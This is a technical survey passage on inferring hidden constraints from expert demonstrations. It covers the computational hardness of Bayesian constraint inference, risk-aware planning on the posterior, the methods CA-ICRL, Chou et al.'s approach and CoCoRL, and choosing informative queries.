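Brunner and colleagues treat the hypothesis as refuted and instead use an older one from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm solves vertex cover with n points in time 2^O(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε above zero. Finding the smallest constraint set would therefore still take nearly exponential time in the worst case. They derive a similar bound for counting the solutions of formulas with two variables per clause, but these formulas may contain negations, which avoided corridors never produce.

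### What greedy search guarantees

Scobee and Sastry identify their own search as a case of the maximum coverage problem, which is also NP-hard. The items to cover are trajectories, each weighted by its probability under the nominal model, and a constraint covers every trajectory it would eliminate. To find these weights, they change the standard forward pass so that it computes the share of trajectories that meet a feature at least once. The standard pass computes the expected number of visits, so a trajectory that crosses three blue tiles would count three times.

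They prove that after i rounds, greedy search has covered at least 1 − (1 − 1/i)^i of what the best i constraints could cover. This guarantee is 75% after two rounds and 70% after three, and it falls toward the 63% mentioned earlier. The proof adapts a known argument about the gap between what greedy search has covered and what the best i constraints could cover. Adding all i of those constraints would close the gap, so at least one of them would close at least 1/i of it. Greedy search picks a constraint at least as good as that one, so each round leaves at most 1 − 1/i of the gap.

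The guarantee concerns how much the chosen constraints cover, not whether they are the true ones. Suppose there are six better corridors with equal returns. Two are orange and pink, one is only orange, two are violet and pink, and one is only violet. Greedy search first forbids pink, which blocks four corridors, and then has to forbid both orange and violet to block the other two. It therefore infers three constraints, although forbidding only orange and violet would block all six corridors. Anwar and colleagues describe the algorithm as inferring the smallest number of constraints that best explain the expert, but this example shows that it can infer more than necessary.

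The exact posterior for this example is easy to find. The single-colour corridors show that orange and violet are certainly forbidden. Given those two constraints, the behaviour gives no evidence about pink, so the probability that pink is forbidden stays at its prior value. Greedy search nevertheless reports pink as forbidden.

### Flipping constraints and the hard-core model

MCMC doesn't need the normalising constant, so Valiant's theorem doesn't rule out a fast sampler. To see when one exists, we can again take corridors with two colours each. We draw each colour as a point and join two points if some better corridor contains both colours. At least one colour of each joined pair is forbidden, so the allowed colours form an independent set, which is a set of points with no two joined.

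Dividing every prior probability by p^n leaves a factor of w = (1 − p)/p for each allowed colour. The posterior probability of an independent set of k allowed colours is therefore proportional to w^k. Physicists call this distribution the hard-core model and use it for gases whose particles cannot occupy neighbouring sites. In the example with red, blue, green and yellow, p = 0.1 gives w = 9. One fitting set allows no colour, four allow one and three allow two, so the weights sum to 1 + 4 × 9 + 3 × 81 = 280. Blue is forbidden with probability 0.68 and red with probability 0.39.

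The standard sampler for this model, Glauber dynamics, picks a colour at random and redraws whether it is allowed or forbidden. If the colour is joined to an allowed colour, it must be forbidden. Otherwise, the sampler allows it with probability w/(1 + w), which equals 1 − p, the prior probability that it is allowed. BICRL's one-flip sampler, applied to hard constraints and a perfect expert, does nearly the same thing, but its acceptance rule makes any given flip between one and two times as likely as under Glauber dynamics.

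The mixing time is the number of steps that the chain needs, from any starting point, to get close to its target distribution. It depends on how w compares with a critical weight:

w_c(d) = (d − 1)^(d−1) / (d − 2)^d

Here d is the largest number of better corridors that any one colour appears in, and it must be at least 3. The formula comes from an infinite tree in which every point has d neighbours. If one colour is allowed, its neighbours must be forbidden, which makes the colours beyond them more likely to be allowed, and so on outwards. This influence dies out with distance when w is below w_c, but when w is above w_c, even very distant colours still affect the colour at the centre.

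| Better corridors per colour, at most | Critical weight | Fast sampling known if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 27/16 ≈ 1.69 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 256/243 ≈ 1.05 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 3125/4096 ≈ 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 10 | ≈ 0.36 | 0.73 |

When p = 1/2, w = 1, so sampling is fast if each colour appears in at most five better corridors and can be hard if some colour appears in six or more. At five, w is only about 5% below the critical weight.

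The table also shows that a prior that favours few constraints can make sampling harder. With three better corridors per colour, the 10% prior used earlier gives w = 9, more than twice the critical weight. When constraints are rare, the posterior strongly favours sets that allow as many colours as possible. Large parts of the graph can then settle into one of two opposite patterns, and the chain can move between them only through very improbable sets that forbid many more colours.

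### The theorems on both sides

Dror Weitz showed in 2006 that the normalising constant can be approximated in polynomial time for any fixed d if w is below w_c. His algorithm is deterministic but slow. Proofs of fast mixing for Glauber dynamics took much longer. *Rapid Mixing at the Uniqueness Threshold* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) credits the breakthrough to Anari, Liu and Oveis Gharan, who in 2020 introduced spectral independence, a measure of how strongly fixing one point can affect the probabilities of all the others. Chen, Liu and Vigoda used this approach in 2021 to prove a mixing time of order n log n for fixed d. The constant in front of n log n grows as w approaches w_c.

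*Computational Transition at the Uniqueness Threshold* (Sly, 2010) proved that approximating the normalising constant is hard for w just above the threshold w_c. *The computational hardness of counting in two-spin models on d-regular graphs* (Sly and Sun, 2012) and *Inapproximability of the Partition Function for the Antiferromagnetic Ising and Hard-Core Models* (2012) extended this to larger w. They show that no efficient randomised algorithm can approximate the constant for every graph unless NP = RP, which would mean that every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm. Few computer scientists expect that. Approximate sampling is equally hard, so the obstacle above the threshold is not specific to one-flip chains.

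A prior of exactly 0.2 with three better corridors per colour is at the threshold. Chen and colleagues proved that mixing there still takes polynomial time, but longer than n log n. Ju, Liu and Yin (2026) narrowed the range in *Fine-Grained Complexity Across the Computational Phase Transition*. For d = 3, the worst-case mixing time at the threshold is between about n^1.5 and n^3, ignoring logarithmic factors.

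They also measured how quickly sampling gets harder above the threshold. If w exceeds w_c by a small fraction δ, the worst-case mixing time grows roughly as exp(nδ²/d) times a polynomial, with an unknown constant in the exponent. The increase is therefore gradual for small n. But the proof of the upper bound covers only δ up to about four millionths, so we can't use the bound to predict the number of steps for a prior like 0.1.

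Flipping several constraints at once doesn't solve the problem in general. Ju and colleagues show that on some graphs, every chain that changes at most c·nδ²/d points per step, for some constant c, has an exponential mixing time.

### Hard for the chain, easy by hand

A chain can get stuck even when the posterior is simple. Suppose there are 20 floor colours and 20 wall colours, and each of the 400 combinations occurs in one corridor that is better than the route the expert takes. If some floor colour and some wall colour were both allowed, the corridor that combines them would be open and the expert would have taken it, so all the floor colours or all the wall colours must be forbidden. With p = 1/2, 2^21 − 1 sets of forbidden colours fit the demonstration, and by symmetry each colour is forbidden with a probability of almost exactly 0.75.

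To get from "all floors forbidden" to "all walls forbidden" by single flips, the chain has to pass through the one set that forbids all 40 colours, and it is in that set for only about one step in two million. A run of 10,000 steps would almost certainly stay on one side, so the estimated probability would be 1 either that every floor colour is forbidden or that every wall colour is.

The hardness theorems are about the worst graphs, and special families can be much easier. Ju and colleagues list several such results. On random graphs where every point has the same large number of neighbours, Glauber dynamics mixes quickly for weights well above w_c. For some well-connected bipartite graphs (whose points form two groups, with links only between the groups, as with floors and walls), there are efficient algorithms for every weight. These algorithms use other representations of the problem,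 and they don't imply that the one-flip chain mixes quickly. We don't know which kind of graph real driving or household tasks resemble.

### What softens the limits

A noisy expert can make sampling easier while the demonstrations are few and not yet very informative. In the 100-cell corridor example with a 10% prior, the chain needed about 1,900 steps to switch from {a1} to {a2}, because it had to go through {a1, a2}. Now let the corridor be route A, with return −2, and let the expert take the only other route, B, with return −3. With β = 1 and three runs along B, it is still possible that neither cell is forbidden, so the chain can also go through the empty set, and a switch takes about 800 steps. After ten runs, the empty set is so improbable that the chain almost never goes through it, and a switch again takes about 1,900 steps.

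With few features, we can compute the posterior exactly by checking every constraint set instead of sampling. On the 10 by 10 grid from earlier, where a forward solve takes 40,000 backups, checking all 2^20 sets for 20 features takes about seven minutes at 100 million backups a second. With 30 features it takes about five days, and with 40 about 14 years. Many tasks have fewer than 20 plausible constraints, so their exact posterior can be computed in minutes if forward solves are this quick.

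Constraints with few parameters avoid the combinatorial problem. An obstacle with two coordinates and a radius, each limited to 50 values, gives 125,000 hypotheses, which take under a minute to evaluate with the same forward solve. The number of hypotheses doesn't grow with the number of cells, but it multiplies with each added obstacle.

The structure of the problem can reduce the computation just as much. Suppose the better corridors that a perfect expert avoids contain 100 colours in total, but the colours fall into ten groups of ten and no better corridor mixes groups. The posterior is then a product of ten smaller posteriors, which can be computed by checking 10 × 2^10 = 10,240 sets instead of 2^100. Hierarchical BICRL would lose nothing by splitting such a problem. For a noisy expert, the groups must also belong to separate choices, because all corridors at one junction share a normaliser.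 If each colour appears in at most two better corridors, the graph consists only of paths and rings, and an algorithm can find the exact posterior for any p by working along each of them.

Further demonstrations can also simplify the problem. When the expert walks on a colour, that colour is known to be allowed and drops out of every clause. If a clause has only one colour left, that colour must be forbidden. But each demonstration also adds new avoided routes, so more data won't always make the posterior easier to compute.

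### The fast-mixing theorem for rewards

Ramachandran and Amir (2007) prove a more encouraging theorem about inferring rewards. They assume a uniform prior in which each state's reward lies between −R_max and R_max, with R_max of order 1/N, where N is the number of states. Under this assumption, they show that PolicyWalk gets within an error ε of the posterior in O(N² log(1/ε)) steps. The proof uses an earlier result about random walks on a fine grid, which requires the logarithm of the posterior to have a limited slope and to be nearly concave (without deep valleys between peaks). The bound on the number of steps grows exponentially with the depth of any valley.

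Small rewards satisfy this requirement because they make the posterior nearly flat. With 100 states, R_max = 0.01, a discount factor of 0.9 and α = 1, all values lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The expert is at most exp(0.2) ≈ 1.22 times as likely to choose one action as another, so each recorded action gives very little evidence. Ramachandran and Amir argue that the limit on rewards is not a real restriction, since multiplying all rewards by a constant doesn't change the optimal policy. But the likelihood depends on α times the values, so if we shrink the rewards, we have to raise α in proportion to still describe an expert who clearly prefers good actions. Valleys could then appear again.

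The theorem doesn't extend to binary constraints, because it relies on the small steps that continuous rewards allow. Suppose a total penalty of 5 is enough to explain why the expert avoids the corridor containing cells a1 and a2. With continuous penalties, the chain can gradually move the penalty from a1 to a2, for example through 2.5 on each, while the corridor remains equally unattractive. With binary constraints, the chain can only get from forbidding a1 to forbidding a2 by first forbidding both cells or neither.

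The theorem still gives no useful bound when the constraints are relaxed with the two-peaked prior considered earlier for ValueWalk. With the narrower peaks (a standard deviation of 0.5), the log prior density for every cell drops by almost 12 between the peaks, which makes the bound far too loose.

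## How can an agent act cautiously on the posterior, and what does planning then cost?

Suppose the learner in the three-route example now has to make the trip itself, and route B is closed. Route A still has a return of −2 and route C a return of −5. Stopping at the start is worth −10, and entering a forbidden cell costs L. After the three demonstrations, cell a is forbidden with probability 0.979 and cell c with probability 0.593, so the expected values are:

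route A: −2 − 0.979 L

route C: −5 − 0.593 L

stopping: −10

The table compares an agent that maximises this expected value with agents that trust a single estimate.

| The agent relies on | Takes A | Takes C | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| the posterior | L below 7.77 | L from 7.77 to 8.44 | L above 8.44 |
| the estimate {a, c} | L below 8 | never | L above 8 |
| the estimate {a} | L below 3 | L above 3 | never |

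The estimate {a} is dangerous because it treats C as free of risk. The agent takes C whenever L exceeds 3, even though the true risk is 59%. If L is 100, taking C has an expected value of −64, while stopping is worth −10.

The estimate {a, c} does surprisingly well here, since its choice is never more than 0.26 worse than the best one. It forbids both routes and doesn't distinguish a near-certain violation from a doubtful one. An agent using it therefore never takes C, because it may as well take the shorter route. This can lose much more when stopping is a poor option. If stopping were worth −100 and L were 90, the agent would take A, with an expected value of −90, although C is worth −58.

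### One solve with averaged penalties

Maximising expected value takes little extra computation. The planner averages each cell's penalty over the sampled constraint sets, subtracts the average from the nominal reward and runs a single forward solve. For 10,000 samples on a 10 by 10 grid, the averaging takes a million additions, or about a hundredth of a second.

The result is exact if penalties add up along the trajectory. For a fixed policy, the expected total penalty is then the sum, over all cells, of the expected number of visits times the mean penalty, even if the constraints in different cells are related. Ramachandran and Amir's theorem about the mean reward relies on the same property.

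Averaging penalties over the posterior can give the wrong expected loss if the harms from separate violations don't add up. The two corridor cells a1 and a2 are each forbidden with probability 2/3, and at least one of them is certainly forbidden. If every violation causes a loss of L, the expected loss from crossing both cells is 1.33 L, which matches the averaged penalties. But if the first violation ruins the whole run, for a loss of L, and a second makes it no worse, the true expected loss is L.

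Planning with averaged penalties also goes wrong if the agent can learn about the constraints on the way. Suppose it can walk up to cell c, see whether the cell is forbidden, and turn back at an extra cost of 1. The expected value of this plan is 0.407 × (−5) + 0.593 × (−11) = −8.56. This is better than every other option once L is above 6.7, but a planner that uses only the averages never finds it.

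Hard constraints have no finite penalty L to average. If a violation is infinitely bad, the agent has to avoid every cell with any chance of being forbidden. Under a uniform prior, those are all the cells that no demonstration has entered.

### Worst cases and bad tails

A cautious user may care more about bad cases than about the average. The worst-case rule picks the policy that does best under the least favourable constraint set that is still plausible. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a less extreme criterion that averages the results over a chosen worst share of cases, such as the worst tenth.

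Risk-averse rules differ most when a constraint is unlikely but possible, so the table uses the 10% prior from earlier. Under that prior, a is forbidden with probability 0.82 and c with probability 0.13. The agent chooses a single route. The last rule depends only on the probability of a violation, not on L.

| Rule | Takes A | Takes C | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| best expected value | L below 4.4 | L from 4.4 to 37 | L above 37 |
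| best CVaR over the worst half | L below 4.1 | L from 4.1 to 18.6 | L above 18.6 |
| best CVaR over the worst tenth | L below 8 | never | L above 8 |
| best worst case | L below 8 | never | L above 8 |
| violation probability of at most 20% | never | always | never |

The worst-case agent behaves the same as the agent that assumes {a, c}. A maximum-likelihood estimate tends to forbid everything the expert did not visit, so it can already be close to a worst case.

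If the plausible constraint sets can all hold at once, the agent can find the worst case with one forward solve that treats every doubtful cell as forbidden. This is too strict if some combinations are impossible. Suppose the learner knows that exactly one of a and c is forbidden. Treating both as forbidden gives A a value of −2 − L, but an agent that tosses a coin between A and C gets −3.5 − L/2 on average, whichever cell is forbidden, which is better when L exceeds 3.

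The planner can handle N sampled constraint sets by changing their weights. Expected value gives each set a weight of 1/N. The worst case allows all the weight to fall on one set. CVaR over the worst tenth is in between, because it caps each set's weight at 10/N. The planner alternates between finding a policy for the current weights and shifting weight towards the sets under which that policy does badly. Each round takes one forward solve, with the penalties averaged using the current weights.

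With 1,000 sets, a standard bound for this kind of algorithm guarantees an error of at most 5% of the range of returns after about 1,400 rounds for the worst case and 460 for the worst tenth. Either calculation takes a few seconds on the 10 by 10 grid. If each forward solve takes an hour of reinforcement learning, the calculation takes about 58 days for the worst case and 19 for the worst tenth.

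The samples also limit how cautious the agent can be. A constraint set with a probability of 0.5% is missing from 100 independent samples 61% of the time, and an agent that plans for the worst case among the samples isn't protected against a set that is missing from them.

### Limits on the probability of a violation

The last rule in the table, a chance constraint, selects the best policy whose probability of violating any constraint is at most ε. The user doesn't have to set a penalty for violations, which is often the hardest number to choose. But any risk of violation up to ε carries no penalty, so the agent takes route C even when L is a million.

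Planning is harder because ε limits the probability of violation over the whole trajectory. With 100 sampled constraint sets and ε = 5%, a trajectory may violate up to five sets, and there are about 75 million ways to choose which five. Finding the path that violates the fewest constraints, known as minimum constraint removal, is NP-hard.

A planner can avoid this search by adding up the probabilities that each cell on the path is forbidden, since the sum is never below the true risk. The sum behaves like an ordinary cost, so methods for constrained Markov decision processes can keep it under ε. But the sum can be far above the true risk. If two cells are always forbidden together, and the probability of this is 5%, a path through both has a true risk of 5% but a sum of 10%.

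### CA-ICRL puts a confidence level into training

Confidence-Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning (CA-ICRL) (Subramanian et al., 2024) handles uncertainty while it learns the constraint. The user supplies demonstrations and a confidence level, such as 90%. The method is meant to return a constraint that, with that probability, is at least as strict as the true one.

The method assigns every trajectory a feasibility between 0 and 1. In the paper's lane-change example, this is the fraction of people who would judge the manoeuvre safe. The learner doesn't know this fraction and models it with a Beta distribution. At 90% confidence, it uses the 0.1 quantile of that distribution, which the true fraction exceeds with probability 0.9.

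For example, Beta(5, 1) and Beta(50, 10) both have a mean of 0.83, but their 0.1 quantiles are 0.63 and 0.77. More data narrow the distribution, which allows a looser constraint at the same confidence.

The network that produces the Beta distribution takes the whole set of demonstrations as input and uses the same transformer encoder to compare the trajectory in question with each one. Each comparison yields two numbers between 0 and 1, which act as fractional votes for "feasible" and "infeasible". The totals determine the two Beta parameters, so additional demonstrations can narrow the distribution.

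As in VICRL, training alternates between improving the policy and updating the constraint network. The constraint is now the quantile, which the algorithm recomputes after each update. The objective has no KL term that pulls the distributions towards a prior.

The quantile has no simple formula, so the implementation reads it from a table with steps of 0.001 and estimates its gradient by finite differences.

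Subramanian and colleagues tested CA-ICRL on five simulated robots with noisy movements and on two highway tasks based on recorded traffic. One highway task required at least 20 metres between cars, and the other limited speed to 40 metres per second. They repeated every experiment 50 times. At a confidence of 70%, the violation rate fell below 30% on every robot except the Biased Pendulum, on which all the methods struggled. CA-ICRL had fewer violations and higher rewards than VICRL and three methods without a posterior, and most of the differences were statistically significant.

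CA-ICRL also varied the confidence between 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% on the Walker robot, with 150 demonstrations. Higher confidence led to fewer violations and lower rewards, as expected. Across the robots, 70% to 80% confidence gave the best balance between the two. With 100 to 300 demonstrations at 80% confidence, the violation rate on the Walker ended below 20%, and rewards rose with the number of demonstrations. CA-ICRL uses this relationship to test whether there are enough demonstrations.

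### Is the stated confidence correct?

The guarantee holds only if the Beta distribution is right, and the training objective does not ensure that it is. The objective depends on the distribution only through the quantile. Beta(5, 1) at 90% confidence and Beta(1.5, 1) at 50% confidence both give a quantile of 0.63, so they fit the demonstrations equally well. A flexible enough network could therefore learn the same constraint at every confidence level by changing the width of its distributions.

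This argument comes from the published formula, but the Walker experiment shows that the confidence level does affect results in practice. One possible reason is that an untrained network with wide distributions has low quantiles at high confidence, so training begins with a strict constraint. Subramanian and colleagues observe that a high level makes the method conservative from the start. But this effect would depend on the network and the length of training, and wouldn't make a setting of 90% correspond to 90% confidence.

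Even with perfect Beta distributions, the guarantee would apply to each trajectory separately. If the errors on ten trajectories are independent and each bound holds with probability 0.9, all ten hold with probability of about 0.35. Optimizing the policy makes this worse because it favors high-reward trajectories that the learned constraint allows, and the network is more likely to overestimate the feasibility of these.

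The violation rates are weak evidence about whether the guarantee holds. If the learned constraint is strict enough in 70% of cases and the policy obeys it perfectly, at most 30% of runs violate the true constraint on average. But a violation rate below 30% doesn't show that the learned constraint is strict enough in 70% of cases. A method with a rate of 25% is within the 30% limit for 70% confidence even if its distributions are meaningless.

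Subramanian and colleagues checked calibration in an appendix. They simulated 250 feasible and 250 infeasible trajectories for each robot, sorted them into five bins by predicted feasibility, and measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies. CA-ICRL had a smaller error than VICRL on four robots and a similar one on the Biased Pendulum.

That test is more than most of this literature offers, but it checks a single predicted probability per trajectory, not the quantile. A cautious lower bound should be too low on average, so if the tested number were the quantile, a perfect score would suggest that the constraint was not cautious. Testing the guarantee itself would require learning constraints from many separate sets of demonstrations and counting how often the learned constraint was at least as strict as the true one. Subramanian and colleagues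 list the lack of any guarantee against violations among the method's limitations.

CA-ICRL is also slow, because it compares every trajectory of the policy with every demonstration. The robot experiments took 80 hours on average and the driving experiments 95, on a machine with two A100 graphics processors. If these times are for single runs, the robot experiments took at least 20 times as long as VICRL's. The confidence level is part of the training objective, so changing it requires retraining. With samples from a posterior, the user could change the confidence level and repeat only the planning.

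### Every obstacle that could explain the demonstration

Glen Chou, Necmiye Ozay and Dmitry Berenson, in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, instead first work out which constraints could explain the demonstrations, then plan. Their robots move in continuous space, and the unknown constraint is a union of boxes, each described by the positions of its sides.

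Under the assumption that demonstrations are locally optimal, a path that bends where a straight line would be shorter must be touching an obstacle at the bend. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions express this as equations and inequalities whose unknowns include the positions of the box-shaped obstacle's sides. The demonstration may determine the position of the side the path touches but leave the position of the far side completely open.

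An optimiser then searches for the largest box-shaped region of parameter values in which every value satisfies these conditions. It removes that region, searches for the next one, and stops when no consistent values remain. Chou and colleagues prove that this takes finitely many rounds and finds the whole consistent set. With a uniform prior, the probability of any part of the set is its share of the set's volume.

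To plan under a chance constraint, the optimiser chooses a trajectory together with several boxes of parameter values for which that trajectory is safe. The boxes must not overlap, so their combined share of the volume is a lower bound on the probability of safety. The trajectory therefore satisfies the chance constraint under the belief, although one with lower cost may exist. The planner can also look for the safest trajectory, or for the one with the lowest ratio of cost to safety probability. When the constraints or the dynamics are too complicated for this, it samples constraints and uses methods such as minimum constraint removal, which lose the guarantee.

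If a sensor detects a violation or a free passage while the robot is following its plan, the robot deletes the hypotheses that contradict the reading and plans again. An exact solution would plan in advance for every possible sequence of readings. If the agent can discover the status of k cells, each can be known to be free, known to be forbidden or unknown, so the number of states grows by a factor of 3^k. On the 10 by 10 grid, ten such cells raise the time for a forward solve from less than a millisecond to 24 seconds, and twenty raise it to 16 days. Chou and colleagues avoid this by always using the best plan for the current belief, and they prepare some of the replacement plans in advance.

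| Task | Unknown parameters | Demonstrations | Time to find the consistent set | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor with a payload of unknown weight | 7 | 1 | 3.3 s | 1.1 s |
| Quadrotor in a maze | 30 | 5 | 1 s | 1 min |
| Robot arm near a shelf | 6, later 12 | 2 | 20 min | 5 to 20 min |

These times are short compared with a sampler's, especially for 30 continuous parameters. They depend more on the number of yes-or-no decisions in the optimisation than on the number of parameters. Updating the maze belief with 30,000 laser measurements takes 1.4 seconds, because each measured point is known to be free or blocked. When the arm hits something, the contact shows only that one of 300 points on its surface is touching an obstacle, and the update takes 30 minutes.

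With the method, the quadrotor with a payload averaged 0.54 violations before it reached its goal, compared with 1.30 for a planner that tried to satisfy randomly sampled constraints and 9.10 for an optimistic planner that avoided only the certain obstacles. In the maze, the method's average control cost was 1.28, compared with 6.29 for a planner that avoided every possible obstacle. The optimistic planner's cost was 5.51 because it kept exploring a probable dead end.

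Chou and colleagues also compared predicted and observed violations. The payload quadrotor's first plan was safe for 69% of the possible constraints, and its four replacement plans for 55%, 56%, 74% and 98% of those still possible. These figures imply 0.53 violations on average, and the observed frequencies over 500,000 trials closely matched the predictions. Because the true constraints in the trials were drawn from the belief itself, the match confirms the planner's arithmetic but doesn't test whether the belief fits a real expert.

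In the arm experiment, the belief wrongly allowed for only one obstacle. It could not represent a box on the lower shelf, and the arm hit that box. After the collision, no single box could explain all the data, so the system switched to two boxes, updated the belief and reached the goal. The arm's joints moved 8.19 radians in total, compared with 18.24 without demonstrations. The system detected its error only by making contact, which is acceptable for a slow arm but not for a car.

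### CoCoRL does without a posterior

The methods described so far work only if the expert's goal is known. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and does not use probabilities over constraints. Its method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), learns from many demonstrators who have different, unknown goals but all obey the same constraints.

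Suppose one safe driver exceeds the speed limit in 20% of time steps and never follows too closely, while another never speeds but follows too closely in 10% of steps. Suppose also that every constraint limits some weighted sum of these two shares. If we toss a coin before each trip to decide who drives, the shares become 10% and 5%, and every weighted sum is halfway between those of the two drivers, so it stays within any limit that both drivers respect. Any other policy with shares of 10% and 5% has the same weighted sums, so it is safe too, even if neither driver drives that way.

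The same argument works for any number of demonstrators and features. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its expected discounted features, and the convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the demonstrators' points. Every policy whose point lies in the hull is safe. The proof requires the demonstrators to be safe, but they don't have to be good at their tasks.

Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set is safe without further assumptions, because for every policy outside the hull, some constraint forbids it and still permits all the demonstrations. CoCoRL is therefore a worst-case rule over every constraint of this form, and it needs no samples or prior. An ordinary constrained reinforcement learning algorithm can then plan with the faces of the hull as its constraints.

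Computing the hull takes negligible time when there are few features, but the number of faces can grow very quickly with the number of features. With 200 demonstrators and four features, the hull has at most 19,700 faces. In general, the maximum grows roughly as the number of demonstrators raised to half the number of features. CoCoRL limits this growth by repeatedly adding the demonstrator furthest from the current hull and stopping when the rest are close to it.

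### How conservative is the hull?

In the three-route example, the hull of the expert's three runs along B is a single point. When B closes, neither A nor C is in the safe set, and neither is stopping, because nobody demonstrated it. The agent needs a default known from some other source to be safe, and it would never take C, however small L is.

The hull can also exclude policies that are obviously better. A driver who never speeds and never follows too closely is outside the hull of the two drivers above, because CoCoRL has no built-in assumption that less speeding is safer. A designer who is sure that a feature is always harmful could add all policies with less of it to the safe set.

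If the reward is also a weighted sum of the features, the best point in the hull is always one of its corners. Each corner is a demonstrator, so in an unchanged environment CoCoRL does no better than copying the most suitable one. It is more useful when the goal or the environment changes. Lindner and colleagues tested both cases at a simulated road junction, where four constraints limited speeding, following too closely, collisions and leaving the road. In one test, they learned the constraints from cars that turned left or right, then used them to find a policy for going straight on. In the other, they learned the constraints among defensive drivers and evaluated the policy among aggressive ones.

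CoCoRL's policies were safe in every setting, while methods that learned a reward penalty often produced unsafe ones. But CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to reach high returns. With fewer, the optimiser sometimes found no policy inside the safe set, so the car stood still before the junction as a fallback. A CoCoRL experiment took about 5 hours, mostly for policy optimisation, compared with 20 hours for the methods that learned penalties.

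The guarantee requires exact knowledge of each demonstrator's average behaviour, but recordings give only an estimate. Suppose there are 200 drivers and four constraints with a discount factor of 0.9, and we want a 95% chance that no constraint is exceeded by more than the equivalent of 5% of time steps. A standard concentration inequality then requires about 1,900 recordings from each driver. Lindner and colleagues' published formula gives about 770, but it appears to omit a square. They also describe a more cautious hull that allows for the estimation error, but it takes more computation and can be empty when there are few recordings.

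## How can uncertainty choose the next demonstration, and what does the choice cost?

If an agent can still reach its expert, it can ask a question instead of planning around its uncertainty. It can use the posterior to work out which question would help most.

In the closed-route task, suppose that entering a forbidden cell carries a penalty of 20. The expected value is −21.57 for route A, −16.85 for route C and −10 for stopping, so the agent stops. Now suppose that the agent may first ask the expert whether one of the two cells is forbidden.

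If the agent asks about c, it will learn with probability 0.407 that c is free. It would then take route C for −5 instead of stopping for −10, a gain of 5. If c is forbidden, the agent stops anyway and gains nothing. Asking about c is therefore worth 0.407 × 5 = 2.04 on average. The agent would gain 8 if it learned that a is free, but the probability of that answer is only 0.021, so asking about a is worth 0.17. Knowing the whole constraint set would be worth 2.16, hardly more than the answer about c alone.

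This criterion is the expected improvement in the decision, or value of information. Other criteria ignore the decision and look only at the uncertainty. If a cell is forbidden with probability p, its variance is p(1 − p) and its entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Variance and entropy are both largest at p = 0.5. The variance is 0.24 for c and 0.02 for a, and the entropy is 0.98 bits for c and 0.15 bits for a, so both criteria also select c.

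A demonstration can bear on several cells at once, so its score has to cover the whole constraint set. Expected information gain is the average drop in the entropy of the distribution over constraint sets. For a yes-or-no question with a truthful answer, it equals the entropy of the answer. For a demonstration, the learner has to subtract the part of the expert's behaviour that is random even when the constraints are known:

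information gain = H(outcome) − average over constraint sets of H(outcome | constraint set)

| Query | Information gain (bits) | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether a is forbidden | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Ask whether c is forbidden | 0.98 | 2.04 |
| Watch another run with B open | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Watch one run with B closed | 1.07 | 2.14 |
| Learn the whole constraint set | 1.12 | 2.16 |

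The agent can nearly answer both questions from one run with B closed, because the expert's best choice is different in each case that matters. If a is free, the expert almost always takes A. If only a is forbidden, it takes C with probability 0.993, and if both cells are forbidden, it stops. When the expert stops, the probability that c is forbidden rises to 0.995, a level that would otherwise take 43 runs along B to reach. When the expert takes A, the agent still doesn't know whether c is forbidden, but it no longer needs to. In another run with B open, the expert would probably take B again, and the agent would still stop afterwards.

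### When entropy picks the wrong question

Under the 10% prior, a is forbidden with probability 0.82 and c with probability 0.13, and the criteria lead to different questions. The entropy is 0.68 bits for a and 0.57 for c, so the entropy criterion selects a. But the agent would currently take route C, and learning that c is forbidden would let it avoid a choice worth −25. Asking about c is worth 2.02, compared with 0.95 for asking about a.

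The value of a question also depends on the penalty for a violation. If the penalty is less than 3, route A is best whatever the answers are, so neither question has any value, even though the entropies haven't changed. Entropy is still a sensible criterion when the agent doesn't know its future tasks, because a constraint that is irrelevant to the current task may matter in a later one.

Neither criterion protects against a model that puts high probability on a wrong answer. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm wrongly marked three cells of open floor as forbidden. If a posterior gave a high probability that those cells were forbidden, their entropy would be low, and an agent choosing questions by entropy would probably never ask about them.

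### Re-running the chain or reweighting it

Papadimitriou and colleagues name active learning, in which the learner chooses its own data, as one of the main uses of BICRL's posterior. The simplest way to score a query is to add each possible answer to the data and run the sampler again. On the 10 by 10 grid, a chain takes about four seconds. Scoring a question with two possible answers for each of the 100 cells takes 200 chains, or 13 minutes. If the query is a starting cell for a new demonstration, each answer is a whole trajectory. Scoring 99 starting cells with 50 simulated trajectories each takes 4,950 chains, or five and a half hours. If each forward solve took an hour, the 200 chains for the questions about cells would alone take about 228 years.

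Reweighting takes much less computation. The learner keeps the constraint sets it has already sampled and multiplies the weight of each set C by P(y | C), the probability of answer y under that set. For a yes-or-no question about a cell, this removes the sets inconsistent with the answer. For a demonstration, the learner needs each set's policy, which the chain has already computed. Saving 10,000 policies for 100 cells and four actions takes about 32 megabytes.

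Each policy covers every starting cell, so the learner can compare all the starts without planning again. If the simulated trajectories have 20 steps, scoring them takes about a billion multiplications, or ten seconds at the speed assumed earlier.

A candidate task with a new goal or a closed route takes more computation, because the saved policies no longer apply. The learner needs one new forward solve for each distinct constraint set in the sample, regardless of how many answers it considers.

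Reweighting fails when few samples keep any weight. The usual measure is the effective number of samples, (sum of weights)²/(sum of squared weights). If 1,000 independent samples represent the posterior in the example and the expert takes route A in the closed-route task, only about 21 samples still fit the expert's behavior. Ten yes-or-no answers that each rule out half the remaining samples reduce 10,000 samples to about ten. If the expert walks through a cell that every sampled constraint set forbids, no samples are left.

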